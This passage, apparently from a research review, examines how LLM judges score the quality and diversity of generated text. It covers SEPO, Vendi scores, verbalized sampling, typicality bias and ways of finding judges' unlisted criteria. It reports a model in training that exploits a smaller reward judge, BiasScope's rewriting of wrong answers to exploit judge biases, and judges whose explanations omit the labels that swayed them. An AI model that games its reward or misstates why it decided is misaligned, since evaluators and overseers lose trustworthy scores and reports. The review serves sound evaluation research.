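In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen and colleagues had their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rate quality one response at a time, which avoided the problem of quality scores for whole sets. Quality fell while diversity rose, so there is no sign that the judge gave much unrequested credit for variety. But the effects of SEPO, their method of rotating among system prompts, differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table shows SEPO's average change from plain sampling over three models.

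| Task | Quality | Set diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | −0.42 | +1.64 | +2.54 |
| Open-ended chat requests | −0.71 | +2.18 | +2.49 |
| Novels, poems and speeches | −0.44 | +1.95 | +2.46 |
| Easy mathematics problems | −0.12 | +0.27 | +1.88 |

Quality fell in all twelve combinations of model and task, by between 0.09 and 1.07 points. The fall was smallest in mathematics, although the solutions there also became much less like the model's usual ones. Perhaps a judge that can check whether an answer is correct has less reason to mark it down for being unfamiliar. Alternatively, the new system prompts may have harmed mathematics less than other writing. One of the three models, Mistral 7B, had little quality to lose in mathematics because its solutions started at an average of only 1.63 out of 5.

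A simpler version of the method, with ten unoptimized system prompts, affected quality differently in two models. On novels, poems and speeches, it raised Llama's diversity by 1.58 points and Mistral's by 1.66, but Llama's quality score rose by 0.24 while Mistral's fell by 1.02. Because the diversity gains are nearly equal, a constant credit for diversity (the λ of the earlier model) can't explain the 1.26-point gap between the quality changes. Most of the gap probably reflects how well each model handled the new instructions. These results can't be used to estimate λ, but they show that a judge's quality score can rise or fall with diversity for reasons unrelated to bias.

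The loss of quality was also uneven within a single model. When Chen and colleagues ran SEPO on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, quality fell by 0.67 points, and the two of the ten system prompts that produced the most novel responses accounted for 41% of the fall. The judge may dislike novelty, or the two prompts may have pushed the model into writing badly. Human ratings of those responses would help show which explanation is right.

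Some of the lost quality is plainly real. One SEPO response to a request for a 50-word story about a toad contained a checklist and the label "50 words", followed by a 58-word story. SEPO's responses were also longer on average for all 95 chat requests that Chen and colleagues checked. If the judge favours length, the scores understate the loss of quality.

Unlike the people who read DDPO's stories, Gemini seems to rate a set as diverse even when its quality is poor. When Mistral had to keep giving different solutions to the same mathematics problem, the sets scored 1.23 for quality and 4.10 for diversity. Under plain sampling, the model with the worst solutions had the highest diversity score, and the model with the best had the lowest. This ordering may be correct, because wrong answers can differ in more ways than right ones. It doesn't rule out that Gemini lowers diversity scores slightly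 for poor quality, but it makes a large deduction unlikely.

### Research proposals that seem novel on their own

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that less diverse groups tended to get slightly higher quality scores. In each group, several copies of DeepSeek-V3 played researchers, discussed a topic and wrote a proposal together. Each kind of group held 50 discussions on each of 20 machine-learning topics.

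Their main measure of diversity is the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct proposals a set contains. For n proposals, it starts from the table of similarities between every pair and divides each entry by n. If e₁, e₂, … are the eigenvalues of the result (numbers that show how the variation is spread over separate directions), then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ eᵢ log eᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the proposals are identical and n if they have nothing in common. DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality of 60 proposals from each kind of group on nine dimensions, using a scale of 1 to 10. Three of the dimensions appear below.

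| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Vendi score within a topic | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.75 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 1.66 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

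Across the five groups, the correlation between diversity and overall quality is −0.74 when diversity is measured with all topics pooled, but 0.02 when it is measured within each topic. Most of the change comes from the group without assigned roles, which has low quality and, when measured within topics, low diversity too. In another of the study's experiments, such a group had a within-topic diversity score of 3.13, which would make the correlation clearly negative again. Five groups are too few to establish a trade-off between diversity and quality.

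The experts' proposals got the highest novelty scores even though they were the most alike. Their 924 titles contained only 729 different words, while the students' 632 titles contained 958. Three of five sample neuroscience titles from the expert groups began with "Multi-Scale". A judge that reads one proposal at a time can't detect this repetition, so each proposal may still seem original.

Novelty also seems to have counted towards overall quality. Across the five groups, overall quality has a correlation of 0.98 with novelty and −0.72 with workability. Novelty was one of the rubric's nine dimensions, so a judge that considered it when rating overall quality was not adding a criterion of its own. A researcher could still draw the wrong conclusion from the quality scores, because a system can gain points for the apparent novelty of each proposal while its proposals become more alike.

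Chen, Tong and colleagues call the differences in quality modest because they cover only 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, while the highest Vendi score is 74% above the lowest. These figures aren't comparable, because the judge used only a narrow part of its scale. Proposals from the same kind of group typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the experts' lead over the students is large, at about one and a half standard deviations.

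Five doctoral students also compared pairs of proposal sets for diversity, and the Vendi score matched their majority judgment 87% of the time. All the sets they saw met a basic standard of quality, so the comparison couldn't test whether people give low-quality sets less credit for diversity.

### Training a model to please a diversity judge

One way to keep quality out of a diversity score is to compare only correct answers. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics. Two solutions count as different only if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it from a different perspective, for example with coordinates instead of pure geometry. The judge, GPT-5.2, groups the correct solutions to a problem by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 solution pairs, while pairs of human annotators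 agreed on 80%.

Common automatic measures did much worse at this task. Rewording a solution, say by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make two versions of one approach score as further apart than two solutions with different approaches. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with such a measure as a reward for varied text, 80.6% of the gain in the measure came from more variation among solutions that shared an approach.

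They then tried rewarding different approaches directly. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use throughout training, so a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, grouped the correct solutions by approach. In the main version, each solution in a group of n received a diversity reward of 1/√n, so rarer approaches earned more. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is the share of olympiad problems solved on the first attempt, and the other columns give the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

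| Training | Accuracy | Approaches, GPT-5.2 | Approaches, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With diversity reward, 1/√n | 29.7% | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| With diversity reward, smoothed 1/√n | 29.4% | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| With diversity reward, 1/n | 29.5% | 1.49 | 1.71 |

By the count of GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, the main version reduced the number of approaches by 38%. More than half of that reduction also occurred with training for correctness alone. Adding the diversity reward reduced the number further, but the judge that supplied the reward measured little change.

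Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the preferences of the smaller judge, Qwen. The judges' counts support this. Qwen counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 before training and after training for correctness alone, but more after every run with the diversity reward. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the runs with the diversity reward also used a different training framework from the correctness-only run. Researchers could test whether the reward caused the reversal by training the model in the diversity runs' framework without the judge's reward and having both judges count the approaches.

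Rewards that don't use a judge can fail in the same way. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that an early version of their reward for unrepeated names led the model to put more names in its stories. The average number of different names in ten stories rose from 28 to 62, and a cap on the reward brought it down to 26. When they rewarded embedding distance instead of their own measure, the distance rose, but the stories' narrative styles became less varied than before training.

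### Scores that combine quality and diversity on purpose

Counting diversity is reasonable when the user wants a useful set. Lee and colleagues built sets of candidate solutions that had the same size and average accuracy but covered different numbers of approaches. The sets with more approaches performed better, whether a vote or a scoring model chose the final answer or a problem counted as solved if any candidate was right.

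Suppose each approach works half the time, and all solutions that follow the same approach succeed or fail together. Four solutions that share one approach include a correct one with probability 1/2. If two follow one approach and two follow another, and the approaches fail independently, the probability rises to 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, even though each solution is still correct only half the time. A higher score for a varied set may therefore be accurate for the set but too high for the individual texts.

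An evaluator who wants to reward both properties still has to prevent a model from earning diversity points with nonsense. DivLM's training reward does this with a threshold. Let Q be a story's quality reward and D its contribution to diversity, from 0 to 1. The reward, before a penalty for short stories, is

R = Q if Q < 2/3, and R = Q + D otherwise.

For most stories, the quality score Q is the share of three checks that the story passes: it follows the prompt, contains no comments about itself and has a proper ending. Badly malformed stories get −1. One sign of a malformed story is that fewer than 30% of its words are distinct, so Q requires some variety within the text.

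Under this rule, at most about 42% of DDPO's stories would have received any credit for diversity, since nearly all lacked an ending and most of them also failed the check for comments. The human raters may have made this kind of deduction on their own, without an explicit rule.

The rule also shows why leakage matters for combined scores. If the quality judge has already added λD for variety, then Q + D equals q + (1 + λ)D, where q is the quality the story deserves, so diversity counts for more than the evaluator intended.

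For evaluation, Chen and colleagues also report what they call gated diversity. If qᵢ is the quality score of response i and d(i, j) is the embedding distance between two responses, then

gated diversity = average over pairs of d(i, j) × [qᵢ ≥ 3] × [qⱼ ≥ 3],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A pair that includes a poor response contributes nothing. They also report the share of responses that score at least 3 for both quality and novelty, and the harmonic mean of the judge's quality, diversity and novelty scores q, d and n:

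H = 3 / (1/q + 1/d + 1/n).

The harmonic mean is low whenever any of the three scores is low, so variety can't fully make up for bad writing.

These measures can rank the methods differently. The table compares SEPO with the simpler version that uses unoptimized system prompts, on 95 chat requests. Positive numbers mean SEPO did better.

| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | −0.38 | −0.45 |
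| Embedding diversity | +0.049 | +0.027 |
| Gated embedding diversity | +0.003 | −0.029 |
| Share of good and novel responses | +12.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Harmonic mean | +0.81 | +0.39 |

On Qwen, SEPO's lead in embedding diversity disappears once the gate removes poor responses (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to +0.015). On Llama, the simpler method scores higher. With that method, 90% of Llama's responses scored at least 3 for quality, compared with 80% with SEPO. If the poor responses are spread randomly across pairs, about 81% of the simpler method's pairs pass the gate, compared with 64% of SEPO's. SEPO's responses were about 11% further apart, which is not enough to make up for having a fifth fewer pairs.

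A different weakness of the harmonic mean is that plain sampling scores poorly on it however good the text is. Chen and colleagues measure novelty against the model's ordinary responses, so plain sampling gets the lowest possible novelty score by design. Over the twelve combinations of model and task, plain sampling's average scores have a harmonic mean of 1.68, and perfect quality would raise it only to 1.74. SEPO's averages give 3.36. The harmonic mean can still help to compare methods that all produce novel text.

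The gate can magnify a judge's bias. If the judge takes a point off for unfamiliar writing, a response that deserves a 3 gets a 2, and the gate then gives it no credit for diversity. Judges also differ in strictness. The five LLM judges that rescored one batch of SEPO's responses gave average quality scores between about 2.9 and 3.6, so the share of those responses that passes a threshold of 3 could differ considerably between judges.

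## Verbalized sampling: evidence that raters prefer typical text

A judge might also mark varied text down. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that people prefer typical text even when it is no better, and that training on their preferences makes chatbots repeat themselves. If LLM judges share this preference, λ in the earlier model is negative for unusual text, and quality scores understate how well diverse methods perform.

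### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a way of prompting in which the user asks a model for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model that is asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke every time, but a single request for five jokes with probabilities yields five different jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10, which tends to increase diversity further.

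In theory, a model with repetitive habits gives the most typical reply to any prompt. It would answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for five would get a list of five different jokes. If the model also gives a probability for each answer, the list should reproduce how common each answer was in its original training data. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials came close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus.

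Asking the model for probabilities may matter less than asking it for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because asking for all the answers in a list worked about as well or better.

### From raters' taste to repetitive models

The argument starts from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and to think better of text that is easy to process. Someone comparing two equally good answers will then, on average, favour the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting reward as

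r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is how good answer y really is for prompt x, and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the answer under a base model, one without any training as an assistant. A positive α is typicality bias, extra reward for being predictable.

Training then looks for the model π that earns the most reward without moving too far from the base model:

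maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the price of moving away. The solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant. The trained model's probabilities are then the base model's raised to the power γ and rescaled, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. For example, if three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the base model, and α is twice β, then γ is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. This sharpening would happen even if the reward matched the raters' preferences perfectly.

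### Estimating the typicality term

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They used logistic regression to predict which answer in each pair was rated more helpful, based on the difference in average log-probability per token.

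The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each ±0.07. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, an answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference went from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. When all 28,283 pairs were used, with a control for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

These figures are clearly above zero, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A correct answer that rambles is both less helpful and less probable, and the regression counts this as typicality bias. Length could have a similar effect, because raters may like longer answers for being thorough, and these answers also tend to have a higher average probability, since the first words of a text are the hardest to predict. Matching the pairs on coherence and length as well would give a fairer estimate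 of this bias.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the regression uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The test supports a positive α but doesn't show how much α narrows a model's output.

Zhang and colleagues also ran five smaller base models on four preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. The range was 57.5% to 60.2% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, and 56.2% to 60.8% in a later version of HelpSteer, which uses human ratings. GPT-4 may therefore lean towards typical text about as much as people do. But Zhang and colleagues didn't match these answers on quality, and good answers may just be more probable.

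Preference data probably isn't the only cause of repetitive writing either. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write stories at each stage of training. Measured by an unrelated base model, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after the stage where the model imitates example answers, and 24.0% less after the preference training that followed. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, the change came before preference training, although the example answers could already reflect raters' tastes if they came from other chatbots. Preference training still had some effect, because it made the stories more familiar to each family's own trained model. Imitation doesn't always make a model less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found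 that it can leave a model more diverse than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

### What happened to the quality scores

If a judge penalises unusual text, verbalized sampling should score lower on quality even when the writing is just as good. *Verbalized Sampling* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score quality with published rubrics for creative writing and humour, and a separate model to measure how far outputs differed in meaning. The table gives averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes, all on scales of 0 to 100.

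| Prompt | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality | Jokes: diversity | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| The same, reasoning first | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
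| The same, over several turns | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.7 |

The basic version of verbalized sampling scored lower on quality than the ordinary prompt, by 0.9 points on poems, 2.8 on stories and 1.2 on jokes. Asking for a plain list lowered scores almost as much, so most of the loss may come from having to write five pieces in one reply. Compared with the list, verbalized sampling made stories 5.1 points more diverse and lowered their quality score by only 0.4. On poems, the two more elaborate versions scored higher than the ordinary prompt. These results don't look like a heavy penalty for diversity, though a penalty could be masking a real improvement in quality.

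The averages also conceal large differences between models. When the models reasoned first, poem diversity rose by 15.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 16.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but quality fell by 8.1 points for GPT-4.1 and rose by 7.8 for Gemini. No fixed reward or penalty for diversity could produce both results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own poems and jokes gained the most from the basic version (9.1 and 6.1 points), and Claude was also the judge, so a second judge would be a useful check. (Two of o3's poem scores under verbalized sampling exactly repeat its scores under ordinary prompts, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error.)

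Zhang and colleagues' own theory is a reason to distrust these scores. If Claude learned typicality bias from human preferences, it will have underrated the more unusual outputs, and the comparison does not correct for this. People did not rate the quality of the writing. Zhang and colleagues claim in the introduction that the method "improves human evaluation scores by 25.7%". This matches the increase in the rated diversity of poems, from 1.90 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people thought the poems were better.

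### Do LLM judges reward predictable text?

Most studies of this question use perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as unsure about each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Predictable text has low perplexity.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of the SummEval news summaries with experts' ratings. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. Unlike the experts, GPT-4 also gave lower scores when the source article was less predictable. This is harder to defend than favoring predictable summaries, since the article's wording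 is not a property of the summary.

However, low perplexity is often a sign of good writing. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity as a quality score instead of prompting a model to judge. On criteria about how a text reads, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for scores from prompted models. It did much worse than prompting on conversations and reasoning problems, so it can't replace prompting for every task.

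Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested whether LLM judges favour predictable text more than people do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they sorted pairs of chatbot answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human votes. Four of the six judges in the main comparison were influenced by perplexity more than people were, as were the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested separately. For most judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that judges overrated predictable text, and reduced the bias by adding strongly biased cases to the prompt as examples.

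Newer studies suggest that predictability explains part of judges' preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adjusted for the probability the judge assigned to each answer, which shrank the measured preference for answers from the judge's own model family by 61%, although something else could make those answers both more probable and better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. A language bias remained even when the perplexity difference was the same.

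In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, an LLM judge and human raters scored 100 stories by people and 100 by chatbots. On all 11 criteria, even originality and novelty, the judge's scores fell as the stories' perplexity rose. Human ratings also fell slightly, and the strongest correlation was −0.23.

But the judge gave every chatbot story 5 out of 5 for originality and the human-written stories an average of 4.68. The human raters scored the two groups almost the same (3.18 and 3.13). Since the chatbot stories all got the same score from the judge, the correlation for originality must come from the human-written stories or from the difference between the two groups. That difference could reflect polish or some other habit of chatbot prose, so the correlation within the human-written stories alone would be more informative.

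### A direct test at each stage of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used their OLMo-2 and Zephyr models as judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability that it chose each story. The table shows how this probability changed with each extra unit of average surprise per token (in natural-log units), with length held fixed. A negative number means the judge preferred more predictable stories. Brackets give 95% intervals.

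| Judge | Asked which is "better" | Asked which is "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | −0.096 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | −0.069 (−0.18 to +0.03) | −0.054 (−0.21 to +0.08) |
| Zephyr, base | +0.024 (−0.01 to +0.06) | +0.040 (−0.01 to +0.10) |
| Zephyr, fully trained | +0.076 (−0.03 to +0.20) | +0.120 (+0.03 to +0.24) |

Training made OLMo-2's writing more predictable but hardly changed its preferences as a judge, and Zephyr tended to prefer the less predictable stories. Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.57 corresponds to about −0.14 on this scale when the choice is close to even, though the comparison is rough because the texts and tasks differ. The interval for the trained OLMo-2 judge on "better" includes both −0.14 and zero, while the interval for the trained Zephyr judge excludes −0.14.

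The stories in each pair also came from two different training stages, so a judge that likes stories from later stages would seem to like predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove this problem by producing less predictable stories from a single Zephyr model, for instance at a higher temperature, but some of the stories were incoherent. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones, and they judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. They never gave these pairs to the LLM judges, which would have been right to mark down the incoherent stories.

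### Responses on which people disagree

In Zhang and colleagues' theory, typicality breaks ties between equally good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested judges in roughly this situation. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared the averages with perplexity and with scores from LLM judges and from reward models (which predict human preferences). All three measures agreed less with people when responses were similar in quality or when the human raters disagreed with one another.

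Some of this drop is expected, because correlations shrink when quality varies less and an average rating is less precise when raters disagree. The result also doesn't show which way the judges err. But it suggests that a judge's ranking of similarly good responses is a poor guide to what people prefer, so even a slight bias towards typical text could determine which one the judge ranks first.

The study also shows how little typical text can vary. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most responses fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 made responses somewhat more varied, but 61.2% of response pairs across the study's open-ended requests still had a similarity above 0.8.

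### Whether both signs can hold at once

A judge can like varied wording and dislike unusual content, since a text can have either without the other. The stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected became more varied in vocabulary and more alike in meaning during training, and an LLM judge nearly always preferred them to the original model's. With separate terms for the two properties, the earlier model becomes

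score = quality + λ_w × variety of wording − λ_u × unusualness of content + noise.

Suppose that rich wording raises a story's quality score by 0.3 points and an unusual plot lowers it by 0.3. These biases cancel out in a story with both, so a method that increases both would seem not to affect quality. This is one possible explanation for XTC's unchanged quality scores.

The essay study by Corsi and colleagues provides some evidence for the first effect, since two of the three models rewarded lexical richness more than human markers did. The evidence for the second is weaker because perplexity doesn't separate wording from content. Rare words raise it throughout a text, while a strange plot twist may raise it for only a few tokens. A judge that gives lower scores to high-perplexity text could be penalizing odd phrasing rather than odd ideas.

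Whether a judge favours typical or unusual text can also depend on the question. The Zephyr model from the imitation stage preferred a scrambled copy to the original story in 87% of pairs when asked which text was more creative, but preferred the original in 88% when asked which was better. *BiasScope* (2026) also lists a "novelty bias", in which judges favour unconventional ideas over practical ones that may work better. A rubric that mentions creativity might therefore turn a penalty for unusual text into a reward.

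To measure the two effects separately, researchers could prepare four versions of each story, combining a conventional or unusual plot with plain or varied wording. People would confirm that the four were equally good, and a judge would then rate each under a rubric that mentioned neither property. Nik Khah and Bahreini's broken stories suggest that making the unusual versions good enough would be the hard part, and it may take a stronger model or human writers.

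## Finding criteria that nobody listed in advance

Researchers can look for unlisted criteria by starting from a judge's verdicts and searching the texts for features that predict them. Rewriting a story with a plainer plot or richer vocabulary can test a criterion only if someone already suspects it, and the variance that Arena-Hard Auto's five criteria left unexplained doesn't identify any particular criterion to test.

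Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for criteria that nobody had listed in advance, using 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers from three public collections of human votes. The study left out prompts with one correct answer, because correctness would have decided most of those verdicts. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose the better answer in every pair. The judges agreed with the human votes about 70% of the time and with one another about 82% of the time. The judges may therefore share preferences that people lack, though random variation in the human votes would also produce this gap.

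### From answer pairs to named features

The search has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a vector d, which represents how the two answers differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 kinds of difference that recur across the pairs. It approximates each d as z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂, where every v is a fixed direction and z is how far the pair differs in that direction. Only about four of the z values can be non-zero for a given pair, which encourages each direction to capture one recognizable difference.
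3. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs with the strongest values on a feature and describes what separates the answers.
4. GPT-5 mini reads 100 other pairs and picks the answer that fits the description better. The description passes if these choices match the sign of z more closely than chance would explain.
5. A regression estimates how the feature relates to winning.

The first four steps don't use the verdicts, so the features describe how answers differ, whether or not those differences affect any judge's verdict. Descriptions of 18 of the 32 features passed. With principal component analysis, an older technique that doesn't limit how many features are active at once, only 4 passed.

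For the last step, let D be 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, and let x be the difference in length. The regression is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βD + γx))),

and the reported effect is the average change in this probability when D goes from 0 to 1. An effect of 5 points means that an answer is 5 percentage points likelier to win when it has more of the feature than its rival, for the same difference in length.

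### What moved the judges but not the people

The LLM judges and people disagreed most clearly about concreteness. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that stressed flexibility or accepted uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter.

Judges also favoured answers about emotions and empathy over answers about personal growth and resilience. People shared this preference, but theirs was at least 7 points weaker. This difference is less convincing than the result on concreteness, because random variation in human votes shrinks an effect towards zero but doesn't normally reverse it.

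Some differences between LLM judges and people may be deliberate. Claude and GPT-5.1 were about 6 points less favourable than people were to answers that fulfilled harmful requests instead of refusing them, which a developer might well want.

Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge answers from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics. Compared with Reddit users, it preferred longer and more formal answers on the academic forum, and was less likely to prefer legal advice that recommended lawsuits or surveillance equipment. But it agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Either GPT-5.1's preferences are mostly the opposite of these users', or the labels were reversed in the data. Someone should check for reversed labels before relying on these results.

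### Why variety could be missing

None of the features that Wedgwood and colleagues discuss is about varied wording or novelty, but this is only weak evidence that these qualities don't affect LLM judges' decisions. The embeddings mainly represent meaning, so two answers that make the same points will have similar embeddings even if one uses more varied wording. The autoencoder may miss novelty because it is designed to find differences that take the same form across prompts, and an unusual wedding toast and an unusual recipe are unusual in unrelated ways. Diversity across a set of answers can't appear in comparisons of two answers.

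The 32 features also predicted the verdicts poorly. Their area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.61 and 0.66. Features from a network trained on the verdicts themselves scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of those 32 had a description that passed. Much of the information in the embeddings about the judges' preferences therefore remains undescribed.

A very long list of criteria is an alternative to open-ended discovery. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, one at a time, and also choose an overall winner. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with severe position bias). For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific,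 and nearly all rated the other as more insightful. The judges that disagreed on the winner had apparently assessed the attributes similarly but weighted them differently. People and judges could likewise agree on which answers are more concrete but give concreteness different weight.

Naming criteria in a rubric doesn't directly set those weights. When Cao and colleagues put six important attributes into the prompt, four judges agreed more with the reference labels. But a linear model based on the judges' earlier attribute comparisons was 2.6 to 3.5 points worse at predicting their new verdicts.

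*BiasScope*, the source of the "novelty bias" mentioned earlier, uses a language model to propose biases. A stronger model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to exploit a known bias. If the judge picks that answer, it has to explain why, and the stronger model reads the explanation and names a possible new bias. To test the new bias, the stronger model rewrites the wrong answers in a separate set of 620 pairs to exploit it. The bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes.

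This test is easy to pass. "Moral licensing" passed for Qwen3-8B although it raised the error rate only from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The rewriting instructions also ask for clear and persuasive text, so a judge might make more mistakes just because the wrong answers are better written. Novelty is on Qwen3-8B's list, but that judge's detailed results give no error rate for it. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes both a novelty bias and a familiarity bias. Both could be real on different prompts, but an evaluator can't tell from such a list which way the judge's scores will err.

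### Whether the judge's explanation names the criterion

*BiasScope* relies on judges' explanations to find new biases. If explanations were reliable, an evaluator could find unrequested criteria just by reading them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested that reliability using labels that should not matter. They showed six judges 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. After each pair, the prompt gave invented labels for the two texts, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and asked again. Each time, the judge chose a text and briefly explained its choice.

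The table gives the results for stories. "Shift" is how often the judge chose the first story when it had the first of the two labels, minus how often it chose that story when the labels were swapped, in percentage points. "Mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950: shift | Mentioned | Human or LLM: shift | Mentioned | Educated or uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
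|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

When a verdict depends on the label, an honest explanation should mention the label under both arrangements. The percentage of explanations that mention it should therefore be at least as large as the shift in verdicts, but it was smaller in all 18 comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the dates shifted the choice by 71 points, and no explanation mentioned them. The true gap between the shift and the mentions may be larger, because the shift is a net figure in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

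On the factual questions, two judges mentioned the date more often, Gemma in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date.

Mentioning a criterion in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the judge's choice. When labels described the writers of the factual answers as Black or white, 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen's mentioned race, but Gemma's choices shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by only 3.

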